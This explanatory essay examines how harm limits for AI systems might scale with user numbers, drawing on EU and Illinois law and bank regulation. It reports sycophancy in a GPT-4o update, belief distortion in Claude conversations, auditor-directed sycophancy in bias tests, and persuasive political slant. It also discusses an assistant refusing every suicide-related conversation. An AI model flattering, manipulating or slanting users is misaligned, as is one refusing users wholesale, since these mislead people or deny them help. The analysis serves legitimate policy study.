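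It is uncertain how far the new duties cover the many ChatGPT answers that don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that search users are only a portion of ChatGPT's users. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess. If the Commission disagrees, the DSA could cover a model's tendency when a user's question triggers a search but not when the same model answers from its training alone.

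These rules would not cover the screening model, because it doesn't search the web or publish other people's content, and the 10 million applicants whose résumés it scores are not its users.

### Computing power, business users and revenue

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer then has to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model that used less computing power. Its criteria include the number of registered end users and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes if at least 10,000 registered businesses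 in the EU have access to it.

Illinois bases its requirements on both computing power and revenue. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the AI Act's figure, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The strictest duties apply to developers of these models whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. California and New York use the same two figures, but only Illinois requires an annual independent audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the audits start a year later, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

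| Trigger | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 45 million monthly users (DSA) | People reached in the EU | Answers per person, and people judged by a model they don't use |
| 10²⁵ calculations (AI Act) or 10²⁶ (Illinois) | Computing power used in training, as a sign of capability | Small models that make many decisions |
| 10,000 business users (AI Act) | Businesses with access to the model | Decisions per business |
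| $500 million in revenue (Illinois) | The developer's financial size | Free or cheap models with many users |

Unlike a count of users, computing power is known before a developer releases a model, so duties based on it can begin before anyone comes to harm. But it is a poor guide to deployment volume. A developer could train a very large model and never release it, while a small model could screen every job application in a country. The models that Bone and colleagues tested could run on a single processor, so they probably fall far below both limits, yet they shared a bias against older candidates.

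The 10,000-business criterion comes closest to addressing the problem of many employers relying on one model, but a staffing agency that screens a million people counts the same as a bakery that screens six. The AI Act regulates recruitment software mainly by classing it as high-risk because of its use, with no minimum number of users or decisions.

A revenue threshold is best suited to identifying developers that can afford the duties. Revenue also tends to rise with use, but the connection is loose when a developer gives a model away or earns most of its money from something else. The Illinois law's more basic limitation is that it covers catastrophic risks rather than mild tendencies. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing those risks. A half-point gap in pass rates is not a catastrophe in that sense, even if it affects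 millions of applicants.

### Whether a larger company may cause less harm

Companies in these tiers have to do more to find and control harm than other companies, which is different from having to meet a lower error rate. Suppose the DSA did cover the screening model, and the vendor measured the half-point gap, described it accurately in its risk assessment and chose a modest correction that halved it. An auditor would check whether the vendor had met its obligations to identify, evaluate and reduce the risk. The Act sets no limit, such as a tenth of a point, on the remaining gap.

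Enforcement so far shows the same emphasis. PPC Land reports that the Commission fined the marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks posed by illegal products, and fined X €120 million for breaches that included failures in its advertising archive. Neither penalty, as reported, depended on the service exceeding a permitted rate of harm.

The DSA may still lower the repair tolerance. Providers have to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, and the legislators mention adjusting recommendation systems to minimise biases that lead to discrimination against vulnerable people. Proportionality depends partly on the provider's economic capacity, so a rich company could have to make a correction that a poorer one could reasonably skip. The legislators also tell providers to avoid unnecessary restrictions on the use of their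 services and to pay particular attention to freedom of expression. A provider therefore has to weigh any harm a correction would do to its users, as well as the cost to the company.

It makes economic sense to begin with audits because much of their cost is fixed, so the reasoning about one-off repairs applies to finding a problem as well as to fixing it. If an annual audit costs €5 million, that is about 11 cents per user for a service with 45 million users and about €11 per user for one with 450,000. This supports requiring more investigation as N grows, even if the release tolerance should stay the same.

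Travis and colleagues (1987) reviewed 132 US federal decisions on cancer risks, comparing the risk to each exposed person with the number of people exposed. They found a pattern closer to a shrinking limit. When few people were exposed, agencies did not act on lifetime risks below about 1 in 10,000, but when the whole population was exposed, that level fell to about 1 in a million.

### How the bank surcharge lowers the permitted probability

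The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, requires the largest banks to hold extra capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. It calibrated this surcharge with a method called expected impact. Let P be the probability that a bank fails, and L the loss that its failure would cause to the rest of the financial system and the economy. The method takes a reference bank, large but not important enough to need a surcharge, with values P₀ and L₀. It then requires the same expected loss from the more important bank:

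P × L = P₀ × L₀

Dividing both sides by L gives the permitted probability of failure:

P = P₀ × L₀ / L

If a bank's failure would do four times as much damage as the reference bank's, its probability of failure must be no more than a quarter as high. The Federal Reserve cannot set this probability directly, but it can lower it by requiring the bank to hold more capital. It used the past losses of large American banks to estimate how much more capital a bank would need.

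The table uses two invented numbers. It gives the reference bank a 1% chance of failing and halves that chance for each additional 1.5 percentage points of capital relative to the bank's risk-weighted assets.

| Loss compared with the reference bank | Permitted probability of failure | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1% | None |
| 2 times | 0.5% | 1.5 points |
| 4 times | 0.25% | 3 points |
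| 8 times | 0.125% | 4.5 points |

Each time the loss doubles, the probability of failure halves and the capital rises by the same number of points. If h points of capital halve that probability, the surcharge is h × log₂(L/L₀), where L is the loss and L₀ is the loss at which the surcharge is zero.

To estimate L, the Federal Reserve considers a bank's size, its links with other financial firms, its complexity, its activity across borders and its reliance on short-term funding. Broughton Micova drew on financial regulation to argue that the DSA's strictest duties should depend on a measure of an online platform's interconnectedness as well as its number of users, because harms can accumulate across services and public institutions can come to depend on a platform.

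The bank rule would be very strict if applied to the screening model. Suppose a gap of 0.5 percentage points is acceptable for a vendor that screens 100,000 applicants from group B, so that 500 of them lose an interview. A vendor that screens 5 million applicants from the group would also be limited to 500 lost interviews, which means a gap of no more than 0.01 percentage points. But like any limit on each vendor's total, the rule would allow fifty small vendors to cause 25,000 lost interviews between them.

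This objection is weaker for banks because the loss from a bank's failure grows faster than the bank. When a very large bank fails, it can bring down the firms that lent to it and force others to sell assets at falling prices, so its failure may do far more damage than the failures of fifty small banks in different years. Most of the harm in the running example grows only in proportion to the number of applicants. The bank rule is a better model for the added harm that comes from employers sharing a model, such as when every employer rejects the same applicant.

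The expected-impact equation also has no term for the benefits of a large bank, since it is a rule for limiting damage. A regulator who used it to decide whether to release a screening model would have to ignore the employers' savings and any improvement over biased recruiters. The argument for the surcharge depends on how much worse a large bank's failure is than a small one's. The economics of a one-off repair can't explain the surcharge, because the cost of holding more capital rises with the size of the bank.

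### Dangerous services below the threshold

Amazon argued against size thresholds when it sued to annul the designation of its online store. It said that dangerous and counterfeit goods are mostly sold on small marketplaces, through social networks and on the darknet, because large marketplaces have reputations to protect. Amazon found it paradoxical that the law places more obligations on the safer services.

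The General Court rejected the claim in November 2025. The judges reasoned that large marketplaces could still expose a significant part of the EU's population to illegal content in future, even if they had checked their goods effectively until now. Small marketplaces also have some duties, including making an effort to check the information that traders give them.

Amazon's point about rates and the judges' point about totals can both be right. Suppose 1% of buyers on a marketplace with 1 million customers receive a dangerous product, compared with 0.05% on a marketplace with 100 million. The small marketplace is twenty times as dangerous for each customer, but it harms 10,000 people and the large one harms 50,000. A regulator that can conduct only one audit has a reason to choose the large marketplace, while a customer choosing where to shop has a better reason to avoid the small one.

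The total number of users also doesn't show whether they are concentrated in one country. A service used by all 10 million people in a small member state could strongly affect a national election, yet it would have less than a quarter of the users needed for designation. Broughton Micova proposed letting national authorities put such platforms forward for designation. When Amazon raised the same gap, the judges answered that elections also take place at EU level, and that a platform in a single country is less likely to create risks for the whole EU. That explains why the Commission supervises the larger services, but it does little to address the risk to the small country.

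EU officials considered other criteria, including a platform's social and economic effects. They rejected these because judging each case separately would take longer, cost more and leave companies unsure of their position. ChatGPT's designation suggests that a simple number doesn't remove all the uncertainty, since the Commission still had to decide what the number applied to.

Because legislators have broad discretion in this field, the judges asked only whether the threshold was "manifestly inappropriate". They could have upheld a threshold of 30 or 60 million by the same reasoning, so the ruling settles less about whether 45 million is good policy than about whether it is lawful. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) went further, concluding that the 45 million figure is well calibrated. It cited the wide range of services the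 threshold had caught, and Temu, which entered the EU market in April 2023 and had about 93.7 million monthly users there by October 2024. This is good evidence that the rule can keep up with fast-growing marketplaces, but weaker evidence that a service with 46 million users needs an audit and one with 44 million doesn't.

### Avoidance and growing burdens

A sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Providers count their own users, and PPC Land notes that the Commission publishes their figures without endorsing the method. The gaming platform Roblox declared 46.6 million users, 1.6 million above the threshold, and the pornography site XNXX is listed at exactly 45 million. Stripchat, also a pornography site, lost its designation in 2025, which the Commission can withdraw once a service has stayed below the threshold for a year. These cases don't show that any provider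 manipulated its count, and the three services may simply be about that size, but a small difference in counting can determine whether a service is designated.

Legislators anticipated some obvious ways to avoid these thresholds. Under the DSA, a provider should, where possible, count each person once even if she uses the service through several websites, so splitting a service across web addresses should not reduce its total. Authorities can ask a fast-growing service to report its user numbers more often. Illinois counts affiliates' revenue, which makes it harder for a large company to avoid the threshold by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

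Limits on computing power may be easier to avoid, because a developer chooses how long to train a model and could stop just short of 10²⁶ calculations. If better methods later achieve the same capability with less computing, a model could fall outside the law without its developer trying to avoid it. Companies have less to gain from staying under a particular line if a duty grows gradually, as the extra capital does in the bank example. A gradual audit is harder to design, although a law could require larger test samples or more frequent tests as volume rises.

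A fixed threshold can also cover more companies over time. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ calculations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Illinois's revenue requirement will exempt small developers from the audits even if their models exceed the limit. The DSA's threshold changes only when the EU's population has changed by at least 5%. By August 2026 there were 28 designated services, more than the Commission originally estimated.

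If more services face stricter rules because they have grown to 45 million users, the law is working as legislators intended. This is less clear for the limit on computing power, since training with 10²⁶ calculations may become ordinary, and a model that passed the limit in 2030 might be neither unusually capable nor widely used. Regular reviews would help, and the Commission must evaluate the DSA again by November 2027.

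Amazon also objected to the present cost, including that of complex changes to its computer systems. The judges held that protecting consumers can justify even significant expense. Amazon gave the court no estimate of what the changes would cost. Without a figure for C, nobody can calculate how much harm per user the duties would have to prevent to be worth their cost, or whether 45 million users is the right threshold.

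## How developers set their own limits

Most AI laws require companies to look for harm but do not specify how much is too much, so developers largely decide that for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both write that having so many users gives them extra responsibilities. But OpenAI's accounts of its release process and mental health safeguards contain no maximum rate for a mild tendency and no rule for lowering an acceptable rate as deployment volume grows. The same is true of the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

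A rule that lowers the tolerated failure rate as use grows would be easy to write. If a developer limited bad answers to at most 10,000 suicidal users a week, the model could fail 0.83% of 1.2 million such users but only 0.56% of 1.8 million.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

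The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test to compare the new version with the old one, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the new version based on the positive results, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

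A larger A/B test would probably not have helped OpenAI, because it was measuring approval and people tend to approve of flattery. More ratings would have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. More data does help an auditor detect a small gap when she counts rejected applicants, because she is directly measuring the outcome she cares about.

OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. It was an easy decision because an earlier version was ready to use. The flattery was also strong enough for OpenAI to recognise within a weekend, while a milder tendency might have stayed in place for months.

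OpenAI then changed its release rules. The tests a model had to pass before release had mostly concerned malicious users. The company committed to also blocking a release over hallucination (stating invented facts), deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. One of its reasons was that "so many people now depend on our models".

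Higher deployment volume is a good reason to test more, since most of the cost of a sycophancy test doesn't depend on how many people use the model. But OpenAI gave no score at which a model becomes too sycophantic to release, so a tester who finds a slight increase in flattery can't tell from the published rules whether to block the update.

A written standard also doesn't guarantee that a model will meet it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

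### Users in distress and users given a bad answer

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentages of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people, assuming about 800 million weekly users, the figure The Decoder used for the same calculation. The last column shows how much less often the updated GPT-5 model gave answers that fell short of OpenAI's standards.

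| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People | Reduction in bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | About 80% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million. If the shares had stayed the same, each number would be 50% higher with the 1.2 billion weekly users of September 2026, though OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially.

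These figures count people who showed signs of distress. They don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress or answered badly. Estimating the harm from a model's tendency requires knowing how many of these people received a bad answer. OpenAI published the reduction in bad answers but not the starting rate, so its report is consistent with very different numbers. If a tenth of the 1.2 million users with suicidal signs had been getting a bad answer each week, a 65% reduction would cut their number from 120,000 to 42,000. If one in a hundred had been getting one, the number would fall from 12,000 to 4,200.

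The test scores can't fill that gap. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated graders rated the new model's answers 91% compliant with its standards, up from 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations because they tend to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates don't represent normal use. The remaining 9% therefore can't be applied to 1.2 million people to conclude that 108,000 got a bad answer. The same caution applies to system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model. A failure rate on deliberately hard prompts is useful for comparing two versions of a model, but it gives neither N nor p for the people who use it.

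Rare conditions are also difficult to count. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among 800 million users, it would flag 504,000 people correctly and about 799,000 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives to find enough real cases. The answers are also hard to judge. The clinicians who rated them agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a limit of, say, 1% bad answers would depend heavily on whose ratings counted.

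### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions also looked for signs that users had actually been misled. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's consumer app between 12 and 19 December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. Disempowerment is seldom directly visible in a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for it, such as Claude confirming a delusion or a user repeatedly handing over personal decisions.

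Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 a day. Sharma and colleagues also found evidence of actual harm, such as users who acted on a conspiracy theory Claude had endorsed or later regretted sending a message it had drafted. They found actual distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, or 48,000 and 18,000 a day at the same volume. The 48,000 would not all be among the 76,000, because the search for actual harm also covered conversations with only moderate potential.

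The researchers think these rates of actual harm are probably too low, since someone who acts on bad advice may never realise it or return to tell the chatbot. Classifier errors could push the estimates either way. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a moderate case rated severe still falls within that margin. When fewer than one conversation in a thousand is severe, a few such errors could change the rate considerably.

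The headline rates also leave out most mild behaviour. On the researchers' scale, ordinary sycophancy or a failure to correct a small factual error counts as mild, so the 0.076% figure does not measure how often Claude flatters people. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated instances of disempowerment compound, but they analysed single conversations and could not follow anyone over time.

Their evidence on ratings helps explain the GPT-4o episode. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. In a separate test, a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine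 why.

### What a rate hides and what a count hides

An average over all conversations depends on what people use the assistant for. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. If many more programmers started using Claude, its average rate would fall even if its advice on relationships stayed the same.

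The choice of unit also affects the measured rate. OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages. If users sent an average of 20 messages a week, that would be about three such messages for each affected person. The rate per message is lower mainly because the total includes all the other messages people send.

Social media companies have published rates of this kind for years. YouTube's violative view rate is the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos, and the company put it at 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020. Meta publishes a similar rate, which it calls prevalence, and estimated that hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of content views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020. These figures don't show which service was cleaner, because Facebook's covers only hate speech, while YouTube's covers violations of any of its video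 rules.

A rate per view has an advantage over a count of videos or posts, since a video that nobody watches does little harm. But it doesn't show the total number of violating views. Suppose a platform reduces its rate from 0.17% to 0.10% while its views grow from 1 billion to 2 billion a day. Violating views still rise from 1.7 million to 2 million a day. The rate also doesn't show whether those 2 million views came from 2 million people or from 20,000 people with a hundred each, which matters a great deal if the effects build up with repetition.

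A raw count has the opposite weakness, because it can rise when a service becomes more popular. A count of removals can also rise when the company gets better at finding violations. Publishing the rate, the number of views and the number of people affected would avoid most of these problems. But these rates count content that breaks a rule, and a slightly flattering or slanted answer usually breaks none, so a model could show a mild tendency in every answer and still have a violation rate of zero.

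### Scale in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its models to reason and behave. Because many people with different intentions may send Claude the same message, Anthropic regards Claude's decisions about how to respond as more like policies than individual choices. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the message. Some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine even if most users mean harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

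This goes beyond the per-interaction standard, because Claude judges all the answers to a message together. But deployment volume still doesn't affect the verdict, which depends on the share of users who would cause harm, how much harm they could do and how much the others would benefit. Those are the same whether a thousand people send the message or a billion.

Anthropic does cite deployment volume as a reason for caution in other passages. It asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because an assistant that talks with so many people could have an outsized effect on society. It also warns that Claude's errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct than one person's. Such harms would be correlated. An accountant who mistakes a harmless pattern of payments for fraud may accuse one client, while Claude could accuse many. Anthropic therefore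 asks Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue instead of taking drastic action on its own, but it doesn't specify an acceptable error rate.

Anthropic also openly accepts that Claude may sometimes do things that turn out to be mildly harmful, because it doesn't want Claude to be overcautious and treats unhelpful answers as a real loss. If correcting a mild tendency makes Claude less helpful, that loss recurs with every answer, which limits how far the correction can go at any deployment volume.

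These passages mostly guide the model's conduct within a conversation. Claude can't detect from one conversation that it praises business plans slightly too much across millions of conversations. A limit on that kind of tendency has to apply to the developer, which can see the pattern and decide whether to release or retrain the model.

### Who should choose the limit

Developers are better placed than anyone else to measure these tendencies. They have the conversation records, can test a model before its release, and can sometimes withdraw a bad update within a day. Regulators are slower, as the delay in designating ChatGPT under the DSA suggests. Definitions of a bad answer also need revising as researchers learn more, so a limit fixed in law could soon rely on an outdated definition.

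A company that writes the definition, runs the test and chooses the cut-off can always pass. OpenAI says its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones, which is understandable but makes it hard to hold the company to a numerical limit. Companies also have an incentive to tolerate harmful behaviour that users like. The Decoder describes OpenAI as under intense pressure to grow quickly and turn users into paying customers. With GPT-4o, OpenAI trusted favourable user data over its own testers' doubts. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for publishing unflattering findings, but each chose what to measure and what to leave out.

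It would make sense for outsiders to choose the measure and the cut-off before anyone knows the results, for the developer to run the tests, and for an auditor to check them against a sample of real use. The auditor might not have to read private conversations, since Sharma and colleagues worked with a tool that summarizes groups of conversations. At a minimum, developers could publish the rate of bad answers along with the reduction. Without that rate, nobody outside the company can use the repair formula to judge whether a further correction would be worth making.

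An outside limit could also do harm if it counted only some failures. If a regulator penalised bad answers about suicide but not refusals, a developer could comply by making its assistant immediately end every conversation on the subject. The measured failure rate would fall to zero, but more than a million people a week would be turned away. To prevent this, the limit would have to count those refusals as failures too.

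## Political slant in assistants used by hundreds of millions

A developer and a regulator could probably agree that an assistant fails when it turns away a suicidal user, but they would find it harder to agree on whether an answer about gun control is slanted, because people disagree about what neutral means. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. Anyone designing a test has to choose one, and the choice can affect which way a model appears to lean.

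### What each test counts as neutral

Many researchers give models questionnaires written for people, such as the Political Compass Test, which asks for reactions to 62 statements and places the answers on an economic scale and a social one. Neutral means the middle of both. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds that larger assistants mostly land on the economic left and the socially liberal side. A score near the middle can be misleading, because a model that chooses options by position and ignores their content also ends up there if the test shuffles their order.

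Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether a model's measured slant depends on who seems to be asking. They gave six models the Compass test and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center. On the 500 Pew questions that most divide the parties, 70% to 77% of the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

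The models may answer the usual test as if someone on the left were asking. When asked to describe the likely asker, they named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. On thirty of the most divisive questions, they picked the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the default lean is real and that such reports may not reveal what causes the models' answers. Their result still makes the total effect harder to estimate, because a conservative who mentions her politics may get quite different answers from one who doesn't.

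Other tests compare a model's output with a balanced source. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news articles to summarise, and counted a summary as neutral if each group got a third of it. Most models gave the right more than a third, up to 66% for one of Google's Gemma models, although several small Qwen models favoured the left. Questionnaires generally find that models lean left. Both results could be correct, because choosing what to include in a summary is a different task from choosing an opinion.

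Equal thirds is also a debatable standard. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) defines a neutral article as one that presents significant viewpoints in proportion and avoids exaggerating fringe views. If nine economists in ten expect a tariff to raise prices, an article that gives each side half the space would not be neutral by that definition. Applying the definition also requires deciding whether the proportions should match the views of experts, voters or published articles.

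The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 judgments of political slant from 10,007 Americans, who compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Participants saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's Gemini models as the most neutral. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that they perceived nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

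An accurate answer can look slanted when the facts favour one party. The three researchers think this doesn't explain their result, because most of their topics involved trade-offs between values that facts can't settle. Instructing the models to be neutral also made their answers look less slanted, particularly to Republicans. A one-line instruction takes almost no effort to write, so developers should tolerate little of this slant before fixing it, even in an assistant with few users, unless the instruction makes the answers less useful.

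### Two developers' tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each in five versions that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A version of GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
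- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, the worst of which was o3 at 0.138. The new models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts affected them more than charged conservative ones. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero.

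The score measures the amount of bias but not which party it helps. A model that amplified every user's politics would score badly, yet its effects on the left and right might largely cancel out in an election, while making both sides more extreme. A model that leaned very slightly towards one party in every answer could score well and affect the result more.

Anthropic's test of political even-handedness uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposite sides, for example by asking for an argument in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and another in favour of Republican healthcare policy. An automated grader checks whether the two answers are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic tested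 its own models with their usual system prompt and GPT-5 without one, and it warns that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader, so it graded its own answers. GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. That consistency is useful, but models can agree because they share an error. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam et al., 2026) found that models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

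The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex or one side got a noticeably more persuasive case. A developer whose assistant gives vague answers would prefer GPT-5 as the grader, and more testing can't settle which grader has the better definition of bias.

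### Under 0.01% of all answers

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. In July 2025 the company told the news site Axios that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that volume, less than 0.01% means fewer than about 250,000 responses a day. ChatGPT grew from about 700 million weekly users then to 1.2 billion by September 2026. If use per person hasn't changed, the upper limit is now about 430,000 responses a day.

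The 0.01% is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rare politically slanted questions are, but it did not publish the share of answers that are political. The table shows how the rate of bias among political answers varies with that share, assuming that all the biased answers are to political questions.

| Political share of all answers | Political answers a day, out of 2.5 billion | Upper limit on the biased share of political answers |
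|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 million | 0.1% |
| 1% | 25 million | 1% |
| 0.1% | 2.5 million | 10% |

These are upper limits, and the true rates could be far lower. But the published figure is consistent with bias in either one in a thousand political answers or one in ten. The last column gives the relevant rate for someone who asks ChatGPT about a candidate.

The count also depends on how slanted an answer must be to show "signs" of bias. OpenAI doesn't give the cut-off, but there must be one, since even its reference answers score above zero. The 0.01% can therefore miss a mild tendency, as can the violation rates that social media companies publish. Such a tendency would show up only in the average lean and its direction. The evaluation also left out behaviour tied to web search, which people may use for news about an election.

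### Persuasion experiments

A slant in an answer matters for an election only if it changes what people think or do. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2025), about 300 Democrats and Republicans discussed unfamiliar political topics and divided a city budget with a chatbot's help. Some chatbots had hidden instructions to take a strongly liberal or conservative line. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position even when it conflicted with their own party's.

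In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested models that argued openly for a candidate. Before the 2024 US election, a conversation with a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

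The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training and prompting a model to persuade increased its effect more than personalising its arguments did, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month after some of the conversations, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

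These experiments show that a model can change political opinions when someone instructs it to. With a mild default lean, nobody has told the assistant to persuade, the user may only want a summary of a bill, and the slant may be one warmer adjective. Dividing the 3.9 points by a hundred to estimate the effect of a slant a hundredth as strong would be doubtful for the same reason as the airport scanner estimates, which inferred the harm of tiny doses from that of large ones. A subtle slant could have no effect, or it could have a more than proportional effect because readers don't notice it and so don't resist it.

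Measuring such a small effect directly would take a very large trial. If a candidate's support were near 50%, researchers would need about 980,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference in support between users of a slanted assistant and users of a neutral one. They could use fewer people if they knew how each person had planned to vote, but they would probably still need more than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

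How long the effect lasts matters as much as its size. Suppose a month of slightly slanted answers moves a regular user's opinion by 0.1 points. If 40% of the shift survives each further month, the total never exceeds about 0.17 points, however long she uses the assistant. If instead 40% survives the first month and then never fades, the total reaches 0.54 points after a year. The experiments followed up after one month, so their results are consistent with both cases.

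### A hypothetical election

Suppose 150 million people vote in an election, half of them use the same assistant, and its slant raises one candidate's support among those users by 0.2 percentage points. The candidate gains 150,000 votes. If those 150,000 voters would otherwise have chosen the opponent, the margin changes by 300,000, and if they would have stayed at home, it changes by 150,000. These numbers are invented. With an effect of 0.02 points, the candidate would gain 15,000 votes.

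A gain of 150,000 votes may decide a close election or change nothing. In a US presidential election, most states give all their electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state, so it also matters where the votes are. If the gain were spread evenly among voters, a state with 5 million voters would have 5,000 of those votes, enough to change its margin by 10,000 if they all switched sides. That would reverse an 8,000-vote lead but not a 200,000-vote one. As with Facebook's reminder to vote in 2010, we can't tell from the total whether any result changed.

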